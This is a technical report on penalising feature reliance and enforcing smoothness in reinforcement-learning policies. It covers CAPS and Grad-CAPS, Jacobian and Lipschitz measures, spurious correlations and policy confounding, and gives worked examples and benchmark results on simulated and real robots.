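# Penalising Feature Reliance and Enforcing Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning Policies

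## Policies, their inputs and the penalties placed on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a physical room, a simulated walking robot or a video game. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a list of joint angles or a screen image, and chooses an action, such as a motor torque or a button press. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the function that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

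A policy can earn high rewards in training and still depend on its inputs in the wrong way. Its actions may change too much when the observation changes slightly, which makes real robots jitter. Smoothness methods reduce this sensitivity. A policy may also rely on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the right action in training but has no stable connection with the task. Feature penalties weaken the effect of chosen inputs to reduce this reliance. Both approaches change the rate at which the action varies with each input.

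### From reward to loss

Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

Neural networks learn by minimising a loss, so the algorithms restate this goal as something to minimise. Robot-control research mostly uses actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return still to come. The actor loss is low when the policy favours actions that lead to high estimated returns. Two of these algorithms recur throughout the field:

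- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and clips its objective to limit how far one update can move the policy.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from a store of past experience. Its actor loss is the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q is the critic's estimate of the return, and α is a weight that rewards randomness.

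Neither loss directly measures how strongly the action depends on the observation. If a twitchy policy and a calm one earn the same return in simulation, training has little reason to prefer the calm one. Researchers supply that reason by adding a regulariser, a term that penalises some property of the policy other than low return:

total loss = task loss + λ × regulariser

The penalty coefficient λ sets the weight of the regulariser relative to the task loss. At zero, training proceeds as usual, and at very large values the regulariser outweighs the task loss. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) uses this form, with the PPO loss as the task loss and a measure of the policy's sensitivity as the regulariser.

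Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) explain in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that a hard limit on sensitivity is impractical because the right limit varies across the input space and nobody knows all the limits in advance. With a penalty, only λ has to be chosen.

### Reward, loss or network

An engineer who wants calmer actions can intervene in the reward, in the loss or in the network architecture.

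Some methods change the reward by subtracting a penalty that grows with the difference between successive actions. Xie and colleagues describe this as the prevailing approach for legged robots but see two problems with it. The agent has to find smooth behaviour through random exploration before it can benefit from it, and the penalty has to stay small so that it doesn't outweigh the task reward, which can leave it too weak to have much effect. Kobayashi and Yamanaka add that the penalty's effect depends heavily on the task's other reward terms.

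A term in the loss works more directly, because the training algorithm can differentiate it and calculate whether raising or lowering each network weight would reduce the sensitivity. This adds computation during training.

The third option is to build the restriction into the network, for example by rescaling its outputs according to their sensitivity. Kobayashi and Yamanaka object that such designs take longer to compute each action, a problem on a robot with a small onboard computer. But Xie and colleagues built a restricted network that is faster to query than an ordinary one.

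### The policy Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The policy Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for each component of the action and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which that action component changes when only that input changes. If the observation shifts by a small amount Δ, the action shifts by approximately J times Δ. For a policy that outputs a probability distribution, *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian of the distribution's mean.

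The Lipschitz constant measures a policy's sensitivity as a single number, the largest ratio of the distance between two actions to the distance between the observations that produced them. It can be defined globally, over the whole input space, or locally, over a stated region. The distinction matters in practice because, as Kobayashi and Yamanaka note, forcing the global constant down makes the policy less expressive, so it can no longer react sharply even where the task requires it.

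A small example makes both quantities concrete. Suppose a drone is learning to hold its height above a floor lamp. Its policy has two inputs, x₁ for how far the drone has sunk below its target and x₂ for how bright the lamp looks. The single action is extra thrust:

a = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The Jacobian of a linear policy is its weights, here the single row [3, 4], and it is the same for every observation. The Lipschitz constant, measured with straight-line distance, is the length of that row, √(3² + 4²) = 5. An observation error of size 0.1 can therefore change the thrust by at most 0.5.

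The worst case occurs when both inputs shift together in proportion 3 to 4. If x₁ rises by 0.8 while x₂ falls by 0.6, the two effects cancel and the thrust does not change. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every policy with more inputs than actions has such directions. Temporal smoothness, meaning small differences between successive actions, requires low sensitivity only along the path that the observations follow, while spatial smoothness requires it in every direction.

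The sizes of weights and Jacobian entries depend on the units of the inputs. If the drone's software recorded brightness on a scale with values ten times larger, the same behaviour would need a weight of 0.4 instead of 4, and a penalty on the weights would barely discourage reliance on the lamp. Comparing entries of a Jacobian makes sense only when the inputs are on a common scale.

### What each penalty does to the drone

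If the two weights are w₁ and w₂, a simple smoothness penalty is λ(w₁² + w₂²), which is λ times the squared size of the whole Jacobian. A feature penalty on the lamp is λw₂², which is λ times the squared size of the lamp's column.

Suppose first that the two inputs vary independently in training and that the task loss is (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 4)², so the best weights for the task are 3 and 4. With λ = 1, the smoothness penalty halves both weights, while the feature penalty halves only the lamp's weight. As λ grows without limit, the drone stops responding to either input under the smoothness penalty, but it still responds to its height under the feature penalty.

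However, the two inputs are probably not independent, because the lamp looks brighter as the drone sinks. Suppose that, after scaling, x₂ equals x₁ throughout training. Any two weights that add up to 7 then produce identical behaviour and the same task loss, so even a very small penalty determines which weights are learned. The smoothness penalty leads to weights of 3.5 and 3.5, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares, while the feature penalty leads to 7 and 0.

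| Training inputs | Penalty | Height weight | Lamp weight | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Independent | Smoothness, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Independent | Feature, λ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Always equal | Smoothness, very small λ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Always equal | Feature, very small λ | 7 | 0 | 7 |

When the lamp is off, x₂ is zero and the smoothed drone produces half the thrust it needs. The drone with the feature penalty flies as before, but the penalty has raised its Lipschitz constant from 5 to 7, so it reacts more strongly to errors in its height reading. A penalty that promotes either smoothness or freedom from spurious features can therefore work against the other.

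Christie and colleagues raise a related objection to penalties on the size of the Jacobian in imitation learning, where a robot copies demonstrations instead of maximising reward. A robot closing a coffee machine should ignore a banana that has moved on the counter but respond if the machine has moved. Shrinking the whole Jacobian makes the robot less sensitive to both changes.

### What counts as generalisation

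In this report, a policy generalises if it still earns a high return, without further learning, when conditions differ from those of training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises this as expected return over a set of test environments. The difference between training and test conditions is called distribution shift, and it takes several forms.

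Observation noise corrupts a policy's inputs without changing the environment. Ahn and colleagues measured its effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An ordinary PPO policy's average return fell from 2,658 with clean observations to 1,343 when each input had a random error of up to half its usual standard deviation.

Changed dynamics alter what an action does, as when the floor is more slippery or the robot carries a load. Benchmarks cover these changes less well than changes to the starting state, which affect the states an agent meets. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 19 varied the dynamics and 42 varied the starting state.

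Unseen levels are new layouts of the same task. The standard test in Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and then measure its return across the full range of levels.

Correlations can also break, as when someone switches off the drone's lamp. Kirk and colleagues describe tests in which each factor takes values seen in training, but in new combinations. If two factors always changed together in training, the agent has had no evidence that they can vary independently.

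Sim-to-real transfer, which means running a policy on a physical machine after training it in simulation, usually mixes several of these shifts at once.

The Lipschitz constant is most directly relevant to noise, because it limits how much an error of a given size can change the action. It is much less informative about a new game level, where the observation may differ so much that the limit is too loose to be useful. It describes only the policy, so any benefit under changed dynamics must be indirect.

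Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is training return minus test return. Kirk and colleagues warn against using it alone, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. This warning is especially relevant to penalties, because a policy trained with too large a λ can do equally badly in training and testing. Comparisons must therefore also include the test return.

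### Entropy bonuses and reference policies

Two other common regularisers in reinforcement learning are easy to confuse with the ones above. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across many actions. SAC includes one, weighted by α. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, say the main motive is exploration, because a policy that keeps trying different actions is less likely to settle early on mediocre behaviour.

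A reference-policy penalty discourages the policy from departing from another policy, called the reference. In language-model training, the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own actions, which is zero when the two distributions agree. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that with a uniform reference, the KL penalty equals an entropy bonus up to a constant.

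Both terms are calculated from the distribution of actions for one observation at a time, whereas a smoothness penalty compares the same policy at two observations. Some smoothness methods, including Kobayashi and Yamanaka's, also use KL divergence, so the presence of KL divergence alone does not show which kind of penalty is being used.

Suppose the drone draws its thrust from a bell curve centred on 3x₁ + 4x₂, with a fixed width. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so an entropy bonus puts no pressure on the weights 3 and 4. A reference-policy penalty pulls them towards the reference's weights. If the reference also responds to the lamp, the penalty helps to preserve that response.

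The separation is less clear in other cases. Murphy shows that, for a finite set of actions, the ideal SAC policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). As α grows, the probabilities even out in every state, and a policy that gives every action the same probability does not depend on its observations. An entropy bonus can therefore reduce a policy's dependence on its inputs, but it does so regardless of which inputs matter.

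These regularisers provide a form of robustness to changes in the reward. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return under altered rewards will not fall below the value of its regularised objective, provided the alterations stay within a set that the penalty determines. This guarantee does not cover changes to the observations, such as those caused by a noisy sensor or a dead lamp. Still, entropy bonuses have sometimes helped with new conditions in practice. Kirk and colleagues report that one improved performance in Cobbe and colleagues' 2019 experiments on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, as did more conventional regularisers.

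## How a policy comes to rely on the wrong input

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for its actions, whichever inputs it used to choose them. If a spurious feature predicts the right action as well as the proper input does, a policy can earn the same return using either one. Some spurious features come from the training environment, such as an on-screen clock that tracks progress through a game. Others arise from the agent's own habits, because an agent that always takes the same path sees patterns that would disappear on a different path.

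### Misleading correlations in the training environments

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The character runs through each level from left to right, and the agents were rewarded for forward progress. Heat maps of what influenced the agents' choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they indicate how far it has got.

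To check whether the scoreboard mattered, the researchers then trained an agent that could see nothing else. It still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

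Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent fits features of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. To isolate it, they keep the underlying task fixed and vary only what the agent sees:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the true state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the positions of monsters, while g_θ produces features specific to one level, such as its background. The function h combines the two sets. Since the levels differ only in g_θ, a policy that does not use the features from g_θ earns the same return on all of them. In a linear control task, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of inputs that came from g_θ.

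A designer who knows which inputs come from g_θ can simply penalise the first-layer weights applied to them. On real screens, those inputs are rarely so easy to separate from the rest. Reliance on the wrong input also occurs outside screen-based tasks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that learned to run needless web searches in response to a cue.

### Correlations that the agent creates

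False reliance can also develop in a single, unchanging environment once the agent settles into a routine. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid world. The agent starts at the left and must reach either a green or a purple goal at the right-hand end. A coloured signal in the starting cell shows which goal is correct. The agent sees the signal only in that cell, but it can remember past observations and always sees its own location. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for each step.

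Early in training, the agent wanders and may approach the goals by any route. Its location therefore does not indicate the colour of the signal, and a good policy has to use the remembered colour. The agent then learns a shortest path to each goal, taking the upper path on green and the lower path on purple. The paths separate at the first move and do not overlap after it, so the agent's location is enough to identify the colour and the remembered signal becomes redundant. Further training repeats these two paths, and the network can stop using the signal without losing any reward.

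The test maze has ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent could have taken the same detour in the original maze, but agents trained with PPO could no longer pick the correct goal after sliding. Their return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once they had committed to fixed paths.

Suau and colleagues call the cause policy confounding. It occurs when a network keeps only some of its inputs, and those inputs predict rewards or next states differently when the agent arrives by its usual route than when an experimenter places it there. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns +1. If an experimenter puts it next to the green goal, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

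More varied experience weakens the false correlation. A deep Q-network (DQN) agent learns from stored experience, including that of earlier versions of its policy. DQN agents that stored 100,000 steps coped with the ice, but those that stored only 10,000 got worse on it as training went on. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-Maze but was not enough in another grid, Key2Door.

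In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated how strongly the agent's location comes to correlate with holding the key. An agent that moves left or right at random holds the key on 83% of its visits to the last cell before the door. An agent that picks the best action 90% of the time holds it on 99.9% of visits, so its training data contain almost no examples of arriving without the key.

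Suau found that PPO could overcome this if training weighted each action by its advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than the critic estimated for that situation. If the critic's estimate depends only on location, the agent that is right 90% of the time gets an advantage of 0.006 for moving towards the door with the key and −0.994 for doing so without it. Rare cases therefore produce much larger corrections than common ones. However, most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch of data, and the fault returned with that rescaling. The experiments covered three small grids designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

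A misleading environment and the agent's own habits can both contribute to the same fault. Suau and colleagues also count Sonic's timer as policy confounding, because the timer tracks the character's position only if the agent plays the same way each time. The T-Maze also shows a limit of feature penalties. A designer could not simply penalise reliance on location, since the agent needs its location to navigate.

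### Measuring reliance

The usual first check is a saliency map, a heat map that shows which parts of an image most affect the network's output. One type colours each pixel according to its entries in the policy Jacobian. Another is made by blurring one small region at a time and recording how much the output changes.

Saliency maps are easy to overinterpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence, and found that only three had further experimental support. The researchers also tested some popular interpretations. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with the tunnel.

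Their experiment with Amidar, a maze game, is more relevant to spurious features. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. Its saliency hardly changed, but the agent's reward fell by different amounts. The saliency map correctly highlighted the score but gave little indication of how the agent would behave when the score changed.

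Pong is an even clearer case. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the vertical positions of paddle and ball have a correlation above 99%. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) produced saliency maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a competent player. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' scores dropped to the level of random play, because the agents had been using the paddle to work out where the ball was. New agents trained on a list of objects that left out the opponent could play whether its paddle was visible or not.

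Intervening on one feature and observing the result tests a policy's dependence on it more directly than a saliency map does, but a fall in score is ambiguous if the change also makes the game harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making Atari games easier, for instance by stopping all the traffic in a road-crossing game. They also tested people on the modified games. People's scores rose on 13 of 15 games, while most agents' scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents playing directly from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The human results make it unlikely that added difficulty caused the agents' losses, although a lower score alone does not identify which input misled the agent.

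A tester can identify reliance on the wrong input by using a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for one feature. The tester gives both inputs to the policy and compares the resulting actions. Unlike the Jacobian, this comparison can measure the effect of a large change in the feature, such as a change in colour from green to purple.

Suau and colleagues used such pairs to track how the T-Maze habit formed. They gave the policy the same ten remembered observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only in the starting cell.

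The method works best when the tester can edit a feature on its own. Swapping a single colour signal is easy, but removing a shadow from a camera image without altering anything else is much harder. It also measures a change in action, which may not affect the return.

### Breaking correlations in critical states

Testing every feature in every state would take too long. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, propose a procedure that concentrates on the states where mistakes are likely to be costly:

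1. Find the critical states. A state is critical if its estimated value is higher than that of every state the agent can reach in one step. These states tend to come just before a large reward, as when a taxi is about to drop off its passenger.
2. Train one network to act as several policies, each with access to a different subset of the features. For each training episode, the program picks a subset at random and hides the rest.
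3. Place the agent in a critical state and force one feature to a new value, which breaks its correlation with the features that normally determine it. Keep only changes that lead to unfamiliar states. The novelty of a state is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited it, or 1 if it never has. With the researchers' threshold of 0.9, only states with at most one visit qualify.
4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from there for a few steps. Flag the state if the original policy does much worse than one of the others.

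The comparison in the last step guards against a false alarm. Forcing a feature to a new value may make the task impossible, in which case every policy should fail. If a policy that never had access to that feature succeeds where the original fails, the original's reliance on the feature is a likely cause of its failure.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on a simulated taxi that they had deliberately trained badly. The taxi's inputs included a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination. They scrambled the destination input during training, which forced the policy to use the description instead. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination does not yet matter.

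In a second task, a car learned to copy the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged the state in which the vehicle ahead runs a red light. Watching that vehicle is misleading there, but in other states the car has to watch it to avoid a collision. A feature penalty with the same coefficient in every state penalises reliance on this input equally in both cases.

The researchers planted both faults, so the results show that ReCCoVER can find a known problem, but not how often it would find an unknown one. The number of feature subsets also doubles with each added feature. The taxi's five features have 32 subsets, and the researchers selected four of these by hand. They describe the work as exploratory.

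### A spurious copy under a uniform penalty

These tests detect reliance after training. A penalty can prevent it during training, but only if it acts on the right inputs. Under a smoothness penalty, the drone that treated its lamp as a second height reading lost half its thrust when the lamp went out. The outcome is worse if the copy reverses instead of disappearing. Suppose the right action is x₁ and a policy chooses w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training, x₂ always equals x₁ and both have unit variance, so the mean squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever the weights sum to 1. Song and colleagues describe the same freedom in their linear control task. With a single training level, a policy can take any share of its action from the useful inputs and the rest from the level's own inputs without doing worse in training.

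A uniform smoothness penalty removes this freedom:

loss = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

As with the drone, the penalty splits the weight evenly. Setting the derivative to zero makes each weight 1/(2 + λ), or 0.476 when λ is 0.1. In training, the policy's action is 0.952x₁, which is nearly right. If x₂ flips sign after training, the two terms cancel and the policy outputs 0 whatever the value of x₁. Changing λ does not help, because the weights remain equal.

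If the penalty is λw₂² instead, the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 bring the whole loss to zero. The policy then chooses the right action before and after the flip.

The uniform penalty can do harm by spreading reliance onto a spurious copy, even when the copy is imperfect. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, squared error alone is minimised only by w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Adding the uniform penalty with λ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.725 and 0.225.

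More varied training reduces the damage. Song and colleagues found that penalties on the overall size of the weights narrowed the generalisation gap in their linear task, though they suspect that their simplified set-up favoured this result. An example with ten training levels suggests one reason such penalties can help. Each level has its own spurious copy of x₁, which equals x₁ in that level and is zero elsewhere. A very small uniform penalty then gives x₁ a weight of 10/11 and each copy a weight of 1/11, because x₁ is useful in all ten levels and each copy in only one. In a new level without any of the old copies, the policy produces 91% of the right action, compared with 50% after training on a single level. Methods that look for relationships that hold across environments exploit the same difference between x₁ and its copies.

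A feature penalty does not need this variety, but the designer has to know which input is the copy. If the designer penalises x₁ by mistake in the original example, the policy learns w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and it does the opposite of what it should when x₂ flips sign.

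## Penalising changes of action over time and between similar states

A policy can rely on the right input and still respond to it too sharply. On a robot, this usually causes action jitter, in which the motor commands switch rapidly between high and low values. Jitter wastes power, overheats and wears out motors, and can make a machine uncontrollable. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) addresses jitter in Neuroflight, Koch and colleagues' neural-network flight controller for quadrotor drones. Neuroflight followed a pilot's commands well in simulation, but on the real drone its motor commands oscillated so fast that the motors could overheat. Only a handful of the trained controllers were fit to fly.

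### A tracking problem with a known answer

Jitter can occur even with simple physics and noiseless sensors. Mysore and colleagues showed this with a task in which the agent follows a target along a line. The agent observes only the error s, which is the target's position minus its own, and an action a moves it by exactly a. The ideal policy is therefore a = s, which closes the gap in one step.

The agents instead learned an almost two-valued response, with a large action in one direction when the error was positive and a large action in the other when it was negative. Suppose the error is 0.3 and the policy can output only +1 or −1. It outputs +1 and overshoots, so the error becomes −0.7. It then outputs −1, and the error returns to 0.3. The agent swings around the target indefinitely, and its action changes by 2 at every step.

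The ideal policy has a slope of 1 everywhere. The two-valued policy is flat almost everywhere but extremely steep at zero error, where a good tracker operates most of the time. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents learn this oscillation early in training and then cannot unlearn it, because small adjustments bring no improvement. They also found that networks were more likely to jitter when they issued commands much faster than the machine could respond.

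### The two penalties in CAPS

Their remedy is Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which adds two regularisers to the actor loss:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖, where s̄_t is drawn from N(s_t, σ)

total loss = task loss + λ_T L_T + λ_S L_S

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. The temporal term L_T compares the actions for two states that followed one another in the agent's experience. The spatial term L_S compares the action for a recorded state with the action for a copy of that state to which the program has added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The designer sets the width of the noise, σ, to match the expected sensor error. [L2C2, a later relative of CAPS, ties the size of this neighbourhood to the distance between successive states.]

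For small changes, both terms depend on the policy's Jacobian, J. The temporal term is roughly the magnitude of J(s_{t+1} − s_t), and the spatial term is roughly the magnitude of J multiplied by a random vector. If the program squares the distance, the average spatial penalty is roughly σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. For the drone with weights of 3 and 4 on its height and lamp inputs, a σ of 0.1 gives 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The temporal penalty is zero for any step in which the effects of the two inputs cancel, but random noise around the same state still produces a spatial penalty.

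CAPS leaves the reward and the critic's training unchanged and needs no extra information from the environment, but it adds three hyperparameters to tune: λ_T, λ_S and σ.

### The smoothness score

Mysore and colleagues also introduced a measure of jitter that later papers have widely adopted. The smoothness score uses a Fourier transform to split the sequence of actions into waves of different frequencies, and then computes

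Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

where f_i and M_i are the frequency and amplitude of wave i, n is the number of waves and f_s is the number of actions per second. Such a signal cannot contain frequencies above half of f_s, so the factor 2f_i/f_s runs from 0 to 1. The fastest possible oscillation counts at its full amplitude, while a slow drift hardly counts at all. Engineers often look for a single peak in the spectrum instead, but the jitter of neural networks tends to spread over many frequencies.

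Lower scores mean smoother actions, but scores from different tasks are not comparable. Halving every action halves the score, and a policy that never acts gets the best possible score of zero, so the score is hard to interpret without the return.

### Benchmark results

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four actor-critic algorithms: PPO, SAC, DDPG and TD3. They trained 11 agents for each combination of task and algorithm. CAPS lowered the average smoothness score (lower is smoother) in all 16 combinations, but it also lowered the average return in nine of them.

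The pendulum task, in which the agent swings a pendulum up and holds it there, shows the usual pattern of smoother actions and lower return. With TD3, the smoothness score (multiplied by 1,000, as in all of the paper's results) fell from 43.9 to 5.9, where lower is smoother, and the return fell from −153 to −173. The researchers explain that smoother agents take longer to reach the goal. In the lunar lander task, the return sometimes fell considerably for little gain in smoothness. PPO's return, for example, dropped from 169 to 141, while its score improved only from 11.4 to 10.0.

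Return rose with all four algorithms on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker. PPO's smoothness improved the most, with its score falling from 6.09 to 1.60 (lower is smoother) while its return rose from 3,735 to 4,257. But returns on Ant varied greatly between training runs, and the standard deviation for plain SAC was almost half its mean.

Other groups have had mixed results with CAPS. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, reran it with PPO and nine training runs per task. They kept the original settings where the tasks overlapped, yet the lunar lander return fell from 170 to −117. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, found a small gain on the same task, from 173 to 187. CAPS therefore does not always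 cause such a drop, but designers cannot assume that published coefficients will work in a new training set-up.

### Tests on a real drone

For the drone, Mysore and colleagues replaced Neuroflight's elaborate reward with one for accurate tracking and a minimum thrust. They compared CAPS with the best Neuroflight controller and with a PID controller, a classical design that computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They also trained policies with only one of the two CAPS terms. Tracking error is the average difference between the rotation rate the pilot requested and the rate the drone achieved.

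| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000, simulation | Smoothness score × 1,000, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

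Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79% but raised the tracking error from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. The researchers considered this error acceptable for flight. All ten of their CAPS controllers could fly, and training took about a tenth of the simulated experience Neuroflight needed.

When trained with only the temporal term, the policy was very smooth in simulation, but its smoothness score, where lower is better, rose about twentyfold on the real drone. The spatial term alone kept the flight score lower, but tracking was poor and the motor commands settled into distinct bands. Mysore and colleagues conclude that the two terms work best together. The smoothness scores support this, but the temporal term alone tracked slightly better in flight, with an error of 7.82 against 9.28 for both terms, a difference within the spread between training runs. Ahn and colleagues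 have since found that a temporal term can suffice in other tasks.

The rewards also differed in the comparison with Neuroflight, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalties. Ahn and colleagues provide a cleaner test with a robot arm that had to hold its tip near a target for one second. They trained PPO with and without CAPS on the same task reward. In simulation, both policies stayed within 10 cm of every target. On the physical arm, the plain policy did so for 8.3% of 36 targets and the CAPS policy for 50%. The jitter had done little harm in simulation, but it kept the real arm from settling. The smoother policy was still imprecise. With a tolerance of 5 cm, it failed on every target, while the plain policy succeeded on 2.8%.

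### Grad-CAPS: allowing steady movement

The temporal term in CAPS penalises every change of action, including changes that the task requires. A car entering a bend has to keep turning its wheel, for example. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise changes in the rate of change. Their method, Grad-CAPS, starts from the difference between successive actions, Δa_t = a_t − a_{t−1}, and uses the penalty

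‖Δa_{t+1} − Δa_t‖ = ‖a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}‖

The steering sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at each step, so the CAPS temporal term penalises them equally. Grad-CAPS compares consecutive changes, and at each comparison it gives the steady turn a penalty of 0 and the zigzag a penalty of 2.

Training can still reduce this penalty by making all changes smaller, which would bring back the sluggishness that Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid. They therefore divide by the displacement, δ_t = a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}, which is the action's movement over two steps. Changes of +15 and −10 differ by 25 and have a displacement of 5, giving a penalty of 5. Changes of +3 and −2 also give a penalty of 5, so shrinking the zigzag does not lower the penalty. For the steadier changes +15 and +10, the penalty is only 5/25 = 0.2.

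Division by a displacement near zero would make the penalty explode. The final version avoids this with the tanh function, which levels off at 1:

L_T = ‖Δa_{t+1} − Δa_t‖ × tanh(‖1/(δ_t + ε)‖)

where ε is a small constant. This safeguard weakens the normalisation. If an action is a single number between −1 and 1, as is common in simulated control tasks, its displacement cannot exceed 2. The multiplier then stays between about 0.46 and 1, and a smaller zigzag does earn a smaller penalty.

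Later papers use the name Grad-CAPS for different formulas. Kwak and Hwang apply tanh to the displacement in the denominator, so their penalty can become very large when the displacement is small. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the normalisation and squares the difference.

### How well Grad-CAPS works

Lee and colleagues first tested agents on tracing waves. On a cosine wave, SAC earned an average reward of −16.6 without a penalty, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with Grad-CAPS. The CAPS agent changed its action least but smoothed away part of the wave. Grad-CAPS followed the waves across the tested penalty coefficients, from 0.05 to 3, while CAPS zigzagged at low values and flattened the waves at high ones.

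They then tried four algorithms on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. Grad-CAPS had the highest average reward in 13 of the 16 combinations, although many of the margins were tiny. Its effect on smoothness was less consistent. The average change between successive actions was lowest with Grad-CAPS in eight combinations, but in four it was higher than with no penalty. This measure puts Grad-CAPS at a disadvantage because it counts steady movement as well as zigzags.

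Some of the reward that Grad-CAPS preserves may reflect weaker smoothing. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, CAPS reduced the average action change by 39% and the reward by 22%, while Grad-CAPS kept the full reward but reduced the action change by only 10%. Grad-CAPS did better on Humanoid, where it cut the action change by 34%, close to the 39% that CAPS achieved, and raised the reward from 7,530 to 8,014. CAPS lowered the reward to 7,076.

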